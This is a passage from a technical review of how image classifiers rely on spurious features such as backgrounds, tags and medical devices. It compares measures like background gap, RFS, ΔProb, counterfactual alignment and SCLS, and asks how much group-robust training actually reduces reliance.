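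How easily a property can be decoded from a network's representation is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it, since the last layer can ignore information that is easy to decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this from language models. In those experiments, researchers removed the information that a simple classifier had found in a model's representation and observed how the model's behaviour changed. How well the simple classifier could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model needed it for its task. A group DRO classifier could therefore rely very little on gender even though a linear classifier can identify gender from its representation 92.5% of the time.

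Removing a feature from the representation helps if someone later replaces the last layer. After a new last layer was trained on imbalanced images, the group DRO network had a worst-group accuracy of 64.1% with the penalty, 23 points higher than without it. But the penalty also removed information about other attributes correlated with gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at detecting whether the person was wearing lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%.

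Changing the representation can also improve the original classifier. UrbanCars is a dataset of urban and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. On this dataset, Deng and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 78.1% for DFR, 82.7% for ERM with the penalty and 87.5% for group DRO with the penalty. The penalty needs labels for both spurious features on every training image. The researchers also chose between versions of each network by average accuracy, which they say may distort the comparison. On Waterbirds, DFR still did better, at 91.3% against 89.9% for group DRO with the penalty.

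### Why ERM learns both features and keeps both

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how the two features develop during training, using artificial data in which they could set the difficulty of each. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label is the product of ten entries, and the spurious feature is the product of four others, which is easier to learn. The spurious feature matches the label in a fraction λ of the training examples.

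A two-layer network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later. Its neurons split into two sets, one for each feature, and the neurons for the spurious feature mostly kept that role after the network learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weight on these neurons relative to the others.

A simplified version of their model shows why the spurious feature persists. Suppose the score is a times the core feature plus b times the spurious feature, both of which are +1 or −1. The average loss is

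λ ln(1 + e^−(a + b)) + (1 − λ) ln(1 + e^−(a − b)).

Before the network has learned the core feature, a is zero and the best value of b is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 2.94 for Waterbirds, where λ = 0.95. Learning the spurious feature leaves less loss to drive learning of the core feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its value without the correlation, or 19% when λ = 0.95. The network still learns the core feature, but more slowly.

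As a grows, the best b gets smaller but always stays above 1.47, half its starting value. (Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) At a = 3, the best b is about 1.57. The score for the right label is then 4.57 on aligned examples and 1.43 on conflicting ones, so the classifier is 100% accurate in every group. Changing only the spurious feature would still move the score by 3.14. With balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best b is zero, which is why a last layer retrained on balanced data can reduce reliance while the representation stays the same.

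The strength of the correlation also affects what the network retains. When λ was about 0.6, the spurious feature became less decodable as the network learned the core feature. When λ was high, it stayed decodable even after long training with regularisation.

A network doesn't always learn the spurious feature first. In another experiment, both features were built up from simpler parts, and the network learned them at the same time. An early version of the network then made mistakes on many aligned examples as well as conflicting ones. JTT uses those mistakes to find the conflicting examples, so the set it selected never overlapped well with the true one, and upweighting it didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

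### How far a new last layer can reduce reliance

Chew and Wang measured how DFR affects reliance using Dominoes, where it is easy to replace one half of an image without changing the other. In their version, the core feature is a photograph and the spurious feature is a handwritten digit. For each image, they measured how much the output changed when they swapped in another photograph (E_core) or another digit (E_spu). They averaged the core feature's share of the total effect, E_core/(E_core + E_spu), across images.

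| Network | Core feature's share |
|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep attention reweighting | 95.2% |
| ERM on images without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

DFR reduced the spurious digit's share from 30% to 18% without changing the representation, so a network can rely less on a feature it still represents. But the digit's share is 4% in a network trained without the correlation, so DFR removed a little under half of the excess.

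Chew and Wang attribute the rest to the way convolutional networks summarise an image. The last convolutional layer produces hundreds of maps, each showing where a certain pattern appears in the image. The network then averages each map into a single number, and these numbers form the representation that the last layer uses. In the ERM network, the same map often responded to both the digit and the photograph, in different places, so its average mixed the two.

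A last layer may need large weights to undo such mixing. Suppose one number in the representation is c + s and another is c + 0.9s, where c comes from the core feature and s from the spurious one. Multiplying the second by 10 and subtracting 9 times the first leaves exactly c. Weights this large amplify any noise in the two numbers, and DFR penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 19 here. Retraining on a small balanced set will therefore probably produce smaller weights that leave some of s in the score.

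These results may be compatible with the separate sets of neurons that Qiu and colleagues found, although the two seem to conflict. For images, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer for each feature and looked at which neurons got large weights. Few neurons got large weights for both features, but a neuron can respond to both and still be useful for only one of the two tasks.

Deep attention reweighting, Chew and Wang's alternative, replaces the plain average over locations with a weighted one. A small added module computes the weights from each image's feature maps. Chew and Wang train this module and a new last layer together on the balanced set. They leave the convolutional layers as ERM trained them, yet the core feature's share was almost as high as in the network trained without the correlation. The ERM network had therefore represented the two features at separate locations,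 and the averaging step had mixed them. On coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature and covers the same pixels as the digit's shape, the weighted average did no better than DFR.

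## How can reliance be measured from outside a model?

To measure reliance directly, a tester changes only the spurious feature of an image, which is easy on an artificial dataset such as Dominoes. The features of an ordinary photograph are harder to separate, so the result depends on both the classifier and how the tester edits the image. Some methods need only the classifier's outputs, while others also need its gradients.

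### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by moving objects from one photograph to another. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad labels, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In the Mixed-Same test images, each object appears on a background from another image with the same label. In the Mixed-Rand images, the background comes from an image with a random label. The measure is the difference in accuracy between the two:

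background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The table gives the results for four ResNet-50 networks.

| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 labels | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine labels, larger set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| Nine labels, smaller set | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points |
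| Nine labels, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 points |

The last row is a check on the measure. That network was trained on images whose backgrounds gave no information about the label, and its gap is close to zero, as it should be.

Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can themselves cause errors. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both have these flaws, so their effects largely cancel out in the gap between the two. If Xiao and colleagues had compared Mixed-Rand with the original photographs instead, the first two networks would have looked almost equally reliant, with drops of 19.9 and 20.7 points. But most of the first network's drop already occurs on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the label.

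The gap depends partly on the classifier's overall accuracy. A fall from 90% to 80% removes a ninth of a classifier's correct answers, while a fall from 50% to 40% removes a fifth. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) therefore also reports the gap as a share of the accuracy on Mixed-Same. If the random labels are evenly spread, one Mixed-Rand image in nine still has a background that matches its object, which also slightly distorts the gap.

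The gap compares two accuracies, so it misses changes in score that don't change the answer, and changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right. Comparing the outputs for each object separately avoids both problems. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with pairs of Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same object at the same size and position. It also compares each Mixed-Same image with a version on a neutral background, in case the result depends on which new background the object was given.

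An average can also hide very bad cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network give the background's label instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph had this effect on 52% of non-insect objects.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Instead of replacing the background, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, disturb one region of the image at a time. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 photographs with ten labels, and annotators outlined the object in each one. The researchers add random noise either to the object's pixels or to the background's, and calculate relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

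RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that mean, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. For a single image, the researchers replace the accuracies with the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

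Three invented classifiers show how the formula behaves.

| Classifier | Accuracy, noisy background | Accuracy, noisy object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0 |

A and B have the same gap, but A's is half of the largest gap possible at its level of accuracy, while B's is only a fifth. C might ignore the background completely and still have an RFS of zero, because it also classifies well when there is noise on the object. A low RFS therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the background.

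Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels and found that the RFS of vision transformers rose with the noise, while that of ResNets stayed mostly stable. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets, so the choice of noise level can determine which network looks more reliant on the background. The results also vary between labels. For example, networks were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than on the ship itself. Equal noise on every pixel disturbs a large region more than a small one, but the results were similar when the researchers equalised the total noise.

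Measuring RFS requires only a classifier's outputs if the classifier already uses the dataset's labels. The networks in this study did not, so the researchers froze each one and trained a new last layer for the ten labels. This requires access to the representation. It also replaces the layer that accounted for much of the difference in worst-group accuracy in the last-layer retraining experiments, so the new classifier's RFS may differ from the original's. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also use a variant, relative core sensitivity, which avoids this problem by keeping ImageNet's 1,000 labels and taking the core regions from another dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M.

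### Editing, adding or isolating one feature

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, use a measure that is very close to the definition of reliance. If f(x) is the probability that a classifier predicts for an input and x′ is the same input with only the spurious attribute changed, then

ΔProb = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

One experiment used classifiers trained to predict the sentiment of tweets, with the tweet author's race as the spurious attribute. The method with the best average accuracy across groups had a higher ΔProb than ERM, so its better accuracy did not come from lower reliance. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, most methods had similar accuracy, but the researchers' own method had a much lower ΔProb than the others.

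The main difficulty is making x′. For the digits, the spurious attribute was rotation, which is easy to change exactly. For the tweets, the researchers asked GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite the parts that indicated race, and any accidental change in tone would also affect ΔProb. Image generators can introduce similar errors. When Xiao and colleagues removed objects from photographs, they filled the holes with strips of background instead of using a generator, which might have learned, for example, that a hole in a flower usually contains an insect.

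ΔProb also depends on how confident the classifier is before the edit. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 2 changes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 if the log-odds start at 1, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 if they start at 6. Changes in log-odds would be easier to compare, provided the system returns probabilities precise enough to calculate them.

If the system returns only labels, a tester can add a feature and count how often the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use images that the classifier doesn't assign to label j, and add a feature that went with j in training, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Their spurious score is

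P(the answer is j with the feature added | the answer was not j before).

They count a network as relying on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1 for every label and every feature tested. The score is easy to interpret for a tag, which anyone can paste into an image. But it misses any effect too small to change the network's answer.

Reliance can also be measured with real photographs that show the spurious feature without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected images such as bird feeders with no hummingbird, which several ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Since nobody edited these photographs, editing flaws can't explain the mistakes. Testing another classifier on them requires only its outputs, although the researchers needed a different network's internal features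 to find the spurious features. The test can miss weaker reliance, because a bird feeder could raise the "hummingbird" score in every image without being enough on its own to produce that label.

### Counterfactual alignment

All these tests require someone to choose a feature or region in advance. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari's counterfactual alignment instead lets the classifier's gradient determine what changes in the image. A second classifier then helps to identify the change. The method uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses an image into a code and a decoder D that turns the code back into an image. The steps are:

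1. Encode the image x to get its code, z₀ = E(x).
2. Calculate how the output of the studied classifier f_b changes with the code, and move the code in the direction that lowers the output: z_λ = z₀ − λ ∂f_b(D(z₀))/∂z.
3. Decode the new code to get the counterfactual image, D(z_λ). Increase λ in steps until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.
4. Give a second classifier f₁ the decoded images from before and after the change, D(z₀) and D(z_λ).
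5. Divide the change in the second classifier's output by the change in the first one's:

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))].

For example, suppose f_b recognises waterbirds and f₁ recognises water. If the waterbird output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the water output falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. The relative change is zero if the water output stays the same and negative if it rises. Both images in the comparison have passed through the decoder, so a flaw it adds to every image affects both.

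Cohen and colleagues chose this ratio over a correlation because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. If the water output had fallen in step with the waterbird output, but only from 0.80 to 0.79, the correlation would be perfect even though the relative change would be less than 0.02.

The result depends on which classifier's output the edits are meant to lower. When the researchers edited faces to lower a "big nose" classifier's output, the average relative change of "bushy eyebrows" was 0.82. When they lowered the "bushy eyebrows" output instead, the average relative change of "big nose" was −0.05.

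Because step 2 requires the classifier's gradient, this "black-box" method can't be used as it stands on a system that returns only scores. A tester could estimate the gradient by making small changes to the code, but that would take many queries. Cohen and colleagues also mention an earlier approach that works even for classifiers with no gradient, in which a separate model learns from examples which way to move the code.

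To validate the method, they built a classifier with a known flaw by adding part of an eyebrow classifier to a smile classifier:

f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 f_arched eyebrows(x).

In the example image, the relative change between the smile classifier and the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 before this addition to 0.97 after it. The eyebrows also visibly changed in the counterfactual image. An older method that edits the pixels directly, without an autoencoder, did not reveal the flaw. It covered the face with small swirls that changed the smile score but not the eyebrow score.

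This is good evidence that the method can detect reliance, but the relative change did not measure how large the reliance was. The eyebrow output fell about 97% as far as the combined output. Since the formula multiplies the eyebrow output by 0.3, that output accounted for only about 29% of the combined fall (0.3 × 0.97). The smile classifier accounted for the rest.

### Relative change and the amount of reliance

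ΔProb measures how a change in the spurious feature affects the classifier. Relative change starts instead from a change in the classifier's output and measures how much the spurious feature changed with it. The two measures can give different results, even in a very simple case.

Suppose an image's code has two numbers, c for the bird and s for the background. The studied classifier's score is ac + bs, and the second classifier's score is s. Reliance on the background depends only on b, the effect of one unit of s on the first score. The gradient of the first score is (a, b), so step 2 lowers c by λa and s by λb. The first score falls by λ(a² + b²) and the second by λb, so the relative change is b/(a² + b²).

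| Weight on the bird, a | Weight on the background, b | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The relative change is zero only if the classifier ignores the background, so it is a good test of whether there is any reliance, but it is less suitable for comparing amounts of reliance. Doubling b from 1 to 2 doubles the reliance but lowers the relative change, because a smaller change in the background is enough to produce the same fall in the score. Doubling a with b fixed at 0.5 also lowers the relative change, from 0.40 to 0.12, although swapping the background would change the score by as much as before.

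Real networks are more complicated than this example, and their outputs can't go below 0 or above 1. But the example shows that a lower relative change after robust training could mean the classifier gives more weight to the core feature, not necessarily less to the spurious one.

### False alarms and misses

The result also depends on what the second classifier has learned. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier whose output falls when the image shows a beach. If a chicken classifier has the same flaw, replacing a farm with a beach lowers both outputs, and the two classifiers look aligned because they share a feature that has nothing to do with chickens.

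This is a particular risk in Waterbirds, because Cohen and colleagues trained their land and water classifiers on images from that dataset. If the usual 95% association held in those images, the water classifier may have learned to respond to waterbirds as well as to water. A bird classifier that did not use the background would then still seem to rely on it, since making the bird look less like a waterbird would also lower the water classifier's output.

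The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the cow classifier responds only to the presence of a beach, while a beach classifier responds only to the presence of a cow. Removing the beach changes the cow classifier's output but not the beach classifier's, so the relative change is zero even though the cow classifier relies entirely on the beach. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several second classifiers trained on different datasets and having experts inspect the counterfactual images.

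The face classifiers are also identical except for the last layer, so an edit that causes errors in the shared layers could change two classifiers' outputs at once without meaningfully changing the face. Using separately trained networks for the second classifiers would make this less likely.

The autoencoder limits what the method can find, because an edit can only change features that the decoder can draw. For faces, Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on high-quality photographs of faces. For Waterbirds, they used one trained on Open Images, a broad collection of photographs, and report that it had difficulty changing the birds' features. The method can miss a spurious feature that the classifier uses if the decoder can't change it. A decoder that changes backgrounds more easily than birds could also distort the relative change.

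### The Spurious Correlation Latching Score

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, use a similar measure for chest X-rays. Their Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) is

SCLS = |d(x) − d(x_cf)|,

where x is the original image, x_cf is the counterfactual image, and d is a separate classifier that detects the spurious feature. If turning a "sick" image into a "healthy" one also removes a pacemaker, d changes a lot and the score is high. SCLS is essentially the numerator of relative change without its sign. The two have almost the same size if the edit changes the studied classifier's output by nearly 1, as most of these edits did.

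The researchers tested SCLS on two sets of X-rays. In one, they had added a black dot to most of the images of patients with pneumonia. In the other, medical devices were common in images of patients with fluid around the lungs. The detector d found the dots perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its AUC for the devices was only 0.82, meaning it would score a random image with a device higher than a random image without one 82% of the time. With a detector this weak, SCLS can miss a device that disappears or react to an unrelated change.

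The usual measures for counterfactual images check whether the edit is small and whether it changes the classifier's answer. Removing a dot passes both checks if the classifier relies on the dot, so these measures don't reveal the problem that SCLS measures. In these experiments, they gave similar results for an ERM classifier and a group DRO classifier, while SCLS was much higher for the ERM classifier.

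SCLS needs more access than relative change does, because its generator trains with feedback from the studied classifier and with images from both classes. The generator here is a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to turn sick images into healthy ones and back. Its training is another possible source of false alarms, because it also rewards the generator for making its output look like real healthy images. Those images rarely contain a dot, so the generator may learn to remove dots even if the classifier ignores them. The low score of the group DRO classifier suggests that this effect was small here, but it could be larger with other data.

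### Why saliency maps are less reliable

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the pixels that most influence a classifier's score, usually calculated from its gradients. It is quick to make and doesn't need an image generator. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal spurious features, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one label. They used the spurious score to select networks that relied on the planted feature and others that didn't.

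The table shows how closely four kinds of saliency map for tagged dog photographs matched a perfect map of the tag. A similarity of 1 means an exact match.

| Type of map | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. The plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the one that didn't. None of the maps reliably showed that a network relied on background blur.

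Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown feature. These measurements alone support that conclusion only weakly, because the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four kinds of map. But a user with just one network can't make this comparison.

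Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about possible spurious features, the median rating for a network that relied on such a feature was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. With a warning, people who saw saliency maps gave a median rating of 4 to a good network and 3 to a flawed one. Only people who had a warning and a different tool, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts that the user names, rejected the flawed network, with a median rating of 2.

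*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious features. Saliency maps can suggest features to test. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how much of the map fell outside the object, they found networks that used water to recognise ships and branches or bird feeders to recognise birds. But the maps were uninformative as a measure of reliance, because their average overlap with the object was similar across networks whose RFS differed greatly.

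A saliency map shows which region of an image a classifier uses, but not which property of that region. Cohen and colleagues found that the maps for "pointy nose" and "big nose" highlighted the same area. Their counterfactual images showed that making a nose less pointy raised the "big nose" score.

### Newer counterfactual generators

Generators have improved a lot since Cohen and colleagues developed their method. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift from older generators, including the one used in counterfactual alignment, to diffusion and related models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. These models could reduce the problems with Waterbirds, where the autoencoder drew birds poorly. But even a realistic image can be misleading about what the classifier uses.

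Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that keeping images realistic doesn't prevent adversarial edits. A classifier's output can have small local dips even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest edit that changes the prediction may end in one of them. The edit is then weak evidence of how the classifier behaves in general. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, first trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly. It then edits the image by following the copy's gradient, and stops only when the original classifier's prediction has changed.

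The same method restricts each edit to a few parts of the image and looks for several different edits. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first edit removes the bow tie, the method blocks that change in the next search, so the next edit has to change another feature. In one example, the classifier stops labelling a face "blond" after either darker hair or an added beard. A single search might have found only the hair and missed the beard, which is evidence that the classifier relies on gender. The extra searches take time, because each step of each search runs the diffusion model.

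Separating correlated features is just as important for measuring reliance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast generators change hair colour and gender together when used to make a face non-blond. With such a generator, a gender classifier's output would change even if the hair classifier used only hair. The relative change would reflect how the generator edits images rather than the hair classifier's reliance on gender. The paper's method, DiDAE, is designed to change such features separately, without the slow gradient steps of other diffusion methods.

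A good counterfactual can also reveal a feature that nobody had planned to test. *DocVCE* (2025) applied a diffusion model to scanned documents and found that adding or deleting an identification number was sometimes enough to change the predicted document type. Earlier work with saliency-type methods had found the same spurious feature, which makes the result more convincing.

The generator that Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* is unsuitable for this purpose. They designed it to avoid changing spurious features because they regard such changes as flaws in an explanation. If it works as intended, a second classifier would detect no change in the background even when the studied classifier depends on it.

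## How much less do group-robust models rely on spurious features when measured from outside?

Group DRO lowers reliance on the spurious feature in the few direct measurements that exist, but some reliance seems to remain, and it is hard to say how much. Cohen and colleagues compared the most methods. They obtained trained networks using the published code for group DRO, JTT and FLAC, then applied counterfactual alignment to each. For Waterbirds, they edited 4,097 test images to lower the network's "waterbird" output and recorded how the outputs of a water classifier and a land classifier changed. They also measured each network's AUC on conflicting images alone, which is the probability that the network gives a random waterbird on land a higher score than a random landbird on water.

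| Training | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

If an edit lowers the baseline's waterbird output by 0.6, a relative change of 0.35 means the water output falls by 0.21. For the group DRO network, it falls by 0.15. The land output rises by about 0.22 and 0.13 respectively. These differences are larger than the reported margins of error, which are at most 0.03. But the land column adds little independent evidence, because every image shows either land or water, and recognising one is much the same as ruling out the other. The experiment also covered only three networks, and results can vary between training runs.

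Adding a constant to every score can't change the AUC, so a better decision threshold can't alone explain the rise from 0.69 to 0.92. The rise could come from lower reliance on the background, better recognition of the birds, or both.

JTT moved in the wrong direction on all three measures, even though the paper's abstract lists it among the methods for which counterfactual alignment detected a reduction. This is probably due more to the particular network than to JTT. Liu and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds. A network that good would score at least 86.7% of waterbirds on land above its threshold and at least 86.7% of landbirds on water below it. If we randomly paired one image from each group, both images would be classified correctly in at least 0.867² ≈ 75% of pairs, so the network's AUC on conflicting images would be at least 0.75. The JTT network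 in this experiment had an AUC of 0.65, so it can't have been as good as the one Liu and colleagues trained.

### What the remaining 0.25 could mean

A relative change of 0.25 after group DRO does not necessarily come from reliance on the background, because the water classifier, which learned from Waterbirds images, may itself respond to birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence that a background classifier trained on the standard images relies on the birds. They reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. A network trained with the usual 95% association identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of 77.4%, which rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds from the test images. After training on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 93.2% with the birds and 93.6% without them.

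The effect on relative change can be large. In the earlier example with two numbers, the studied classifier's score is ac + bs, where c describes the bird and s the background. Suppose that the water classifier's score is s + kc, so that k is the weight it gives to the bird. The edit lowers c by λa and s by λb, which makes the relative change

(b + ka)/(a² + b²).

The table sets a = 1 and shows which values of b would produce the measured 0.35 and 0.25.

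| Water classifier's weight on the bird, k | Baseline's weight on the background, b | Group DRO's weight on the background, b | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

(Each equation also has a second solution, in which the background counts for more than twice as much as the bird. A network like that would probably have an AUC below 0.5 on conflicting images, so it doesn't fit the results.)

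If the water classifier ignored birds, the measurements would imply that group DRO cut the weight on the background by about a third. If k were 0.25, they would imply that group DRO removed the reliance completely. But the reduction could be smaller than a third. With k = 0 and b fixed at 0.41, raising the weight on the bird from 1 to 1.21 would by itself lower the relative change from 0.35 to 0.25. In this simple model, the Waterbirds result is compatible with anything from no reduction in reliance to complete removal.

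The measured values could also overstate the reliance of the two networks in the table's first row, because the autoencoder has difficulty with birds. If the edits made only half the intended change to the bird, these networks would have relative changes of 0.61 and 0.47 instead of 0.35 and 0.25.

Cohen and colleagues didn't include a control network trained on images without the usual association. Such a network should rely little on the background, so its relative change would show roughly what value the measure gives when reliance is low.

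They did find a hint that the group DRO network uses features of the bird. In one mallard image, edits that lowered this network's output made the nostrils smaller and the head's colours brighter. Nostril size could be a real cue, since some seabirds have an enlarged salt-removing gland at the base of the beak, but mallards don't. One image is also too little evidence to show whether the network uses the bird.

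### Blond hair and gender

On CelebA, the relative changes are much smaller. Cohen and colleagues edited 1,024 test images to lower each network's "blond" output and measured the response of a "male" classifier. The group DRO and FLAC experiments used different training set-ups, each with its own baseline, so readers can't tell from the table which method is better. JTT is missing because its code ran into memory problems.

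| Training | Relative change, male | AUC on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for group DRO | −0.052 ± 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Group DRO | 0.025 ± 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Baseline for FLAC | −0.081 ± 0.016 | 0.77 |
| FLAC, α = 30,000 | −0.039 ± 0.009 | 0.93 |
| FLAC, α = 60,000 | −0.051 ± 0.010 | 0.92 |

The negative values mean that making a face less blond also raised the second classifier's male output slightly, as one would expect from a network that uses being male as evidence against blond hair. When the baseline's blond output falls by 0.6, the male output rises by only 0.03. After group DRO, the male output falls by 0.015 for the same drop in blond output.

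Overcorrection may explain the change of sign, since it can be optimal for the worst group, as in the two-feature model with harder conflicting images. But the averages don't establish this, because positive and negative changes cancel. If the edits raised the male output by 0.2 in half the faces and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the average would be zero even though gender changed in every image. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this problem.

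The measure may also be insensitive here, because a gender classifier is often very confident and its output may barely change even if the face changes a lot.

The AUC column is more informative. On CelebA, even the first baseline ranked blond men above non-blond women 91% of the time, so group DRO had little room to improve the ranking. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised the AUC by 23 points. This fits Seo and Han's finding that a better threshold accounts for more of group DRO's advantage on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

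FLAC roughly halved the relative change at α = 30,000. Doubling the penalty strength gave a slightly worse result, but the difference is within the margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger penalty either reduces reliance further or does harm.

### Dots and medical devices in chest X-rays

The largest measured reductions come from the two sets of chest X-rays on which Kumar, Fathi and colleagues tested the SCLS. This score is the change in a detector's output when a generator turns sick images into healthy ones or the reverse. They trained an ERM classifier and a group DRO classifier on each set. According to their group counts, the added black dot in one set appears in 78% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. In the other set, medical devices appear in 91% of the images with fluid around the lungs and 9% of the healthy ones.

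Dividing the SCLS by the average change in the studied classifier's own output gives an approximate relative change, without its sign.

| | Dots, ERM | Dots, group DRO | Devices, ERM | Devices, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Ratio | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Group DRO lowered the SCLS by 85% for dots and 71% for devices. The edited images look consistent with this. For the ERM classifier, the generator removed the device to make a sick patient look healthy and enlarged the dot to make a healthy patient with a dot look sick. For the group DRO classifier, it left the dots and devices almost unchanged and altered the lungs, where the signs of disease should be. Group DRO was also more accurate on the conflicting groups and about as accurate on the aligned ones.

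The remaining 0.12 and 0.22 may overstate the group DRO classifiers' reliance. The device detector was weak, and if it was trained on images in which devices and disease usually occur together, it may also respond to disease. Removing signs of disease from the lungs would then lower its output even if the device stayed in the image. The dot detector is less likely to have this problem because it recognised dots perfectly, but the generator's training may also lead it to remove some dots that the classifier ignores.

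The SCLS could also overstate the reduction, because the generator has to change the classifier's prediction while altering the image as little as possible. Suppose an X-ray has log-odds of 3 for "sick" under both training methods, and the dot adds 5 to the log-odds under ERM but only 2 after group DRO. Under ERM, erasing the dot lowers the log-odds to −2 and changes the prediction. After group DRO, erasing it lowers them only to 1, so the generator has to alter the lungs anyway and may leave the dot alone. The SCLS could then fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, although the dot's effect fell by only 60%.

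A simpler test for the dots avoids both problems. The researchers added the dots themselves, so they could compare the classifier's output for the same X-ray with and without one. That would measure reliance directly, without a generator or detector.

### New last layers for ImageNet classifiers

Much of the evidence on DFR concerns accuracy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), for example, reproduced its gains in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on images labelled benign or malignant, where the spurious feature was coloured patches. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured reliance on backgrounds more directly. They fitted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with three alternative last layers for the nine labels of ImageNet-9. They trained one on the original photographs, one on Mixed-Rand images, which have random backgrounds, and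 one on equal numbers of both.

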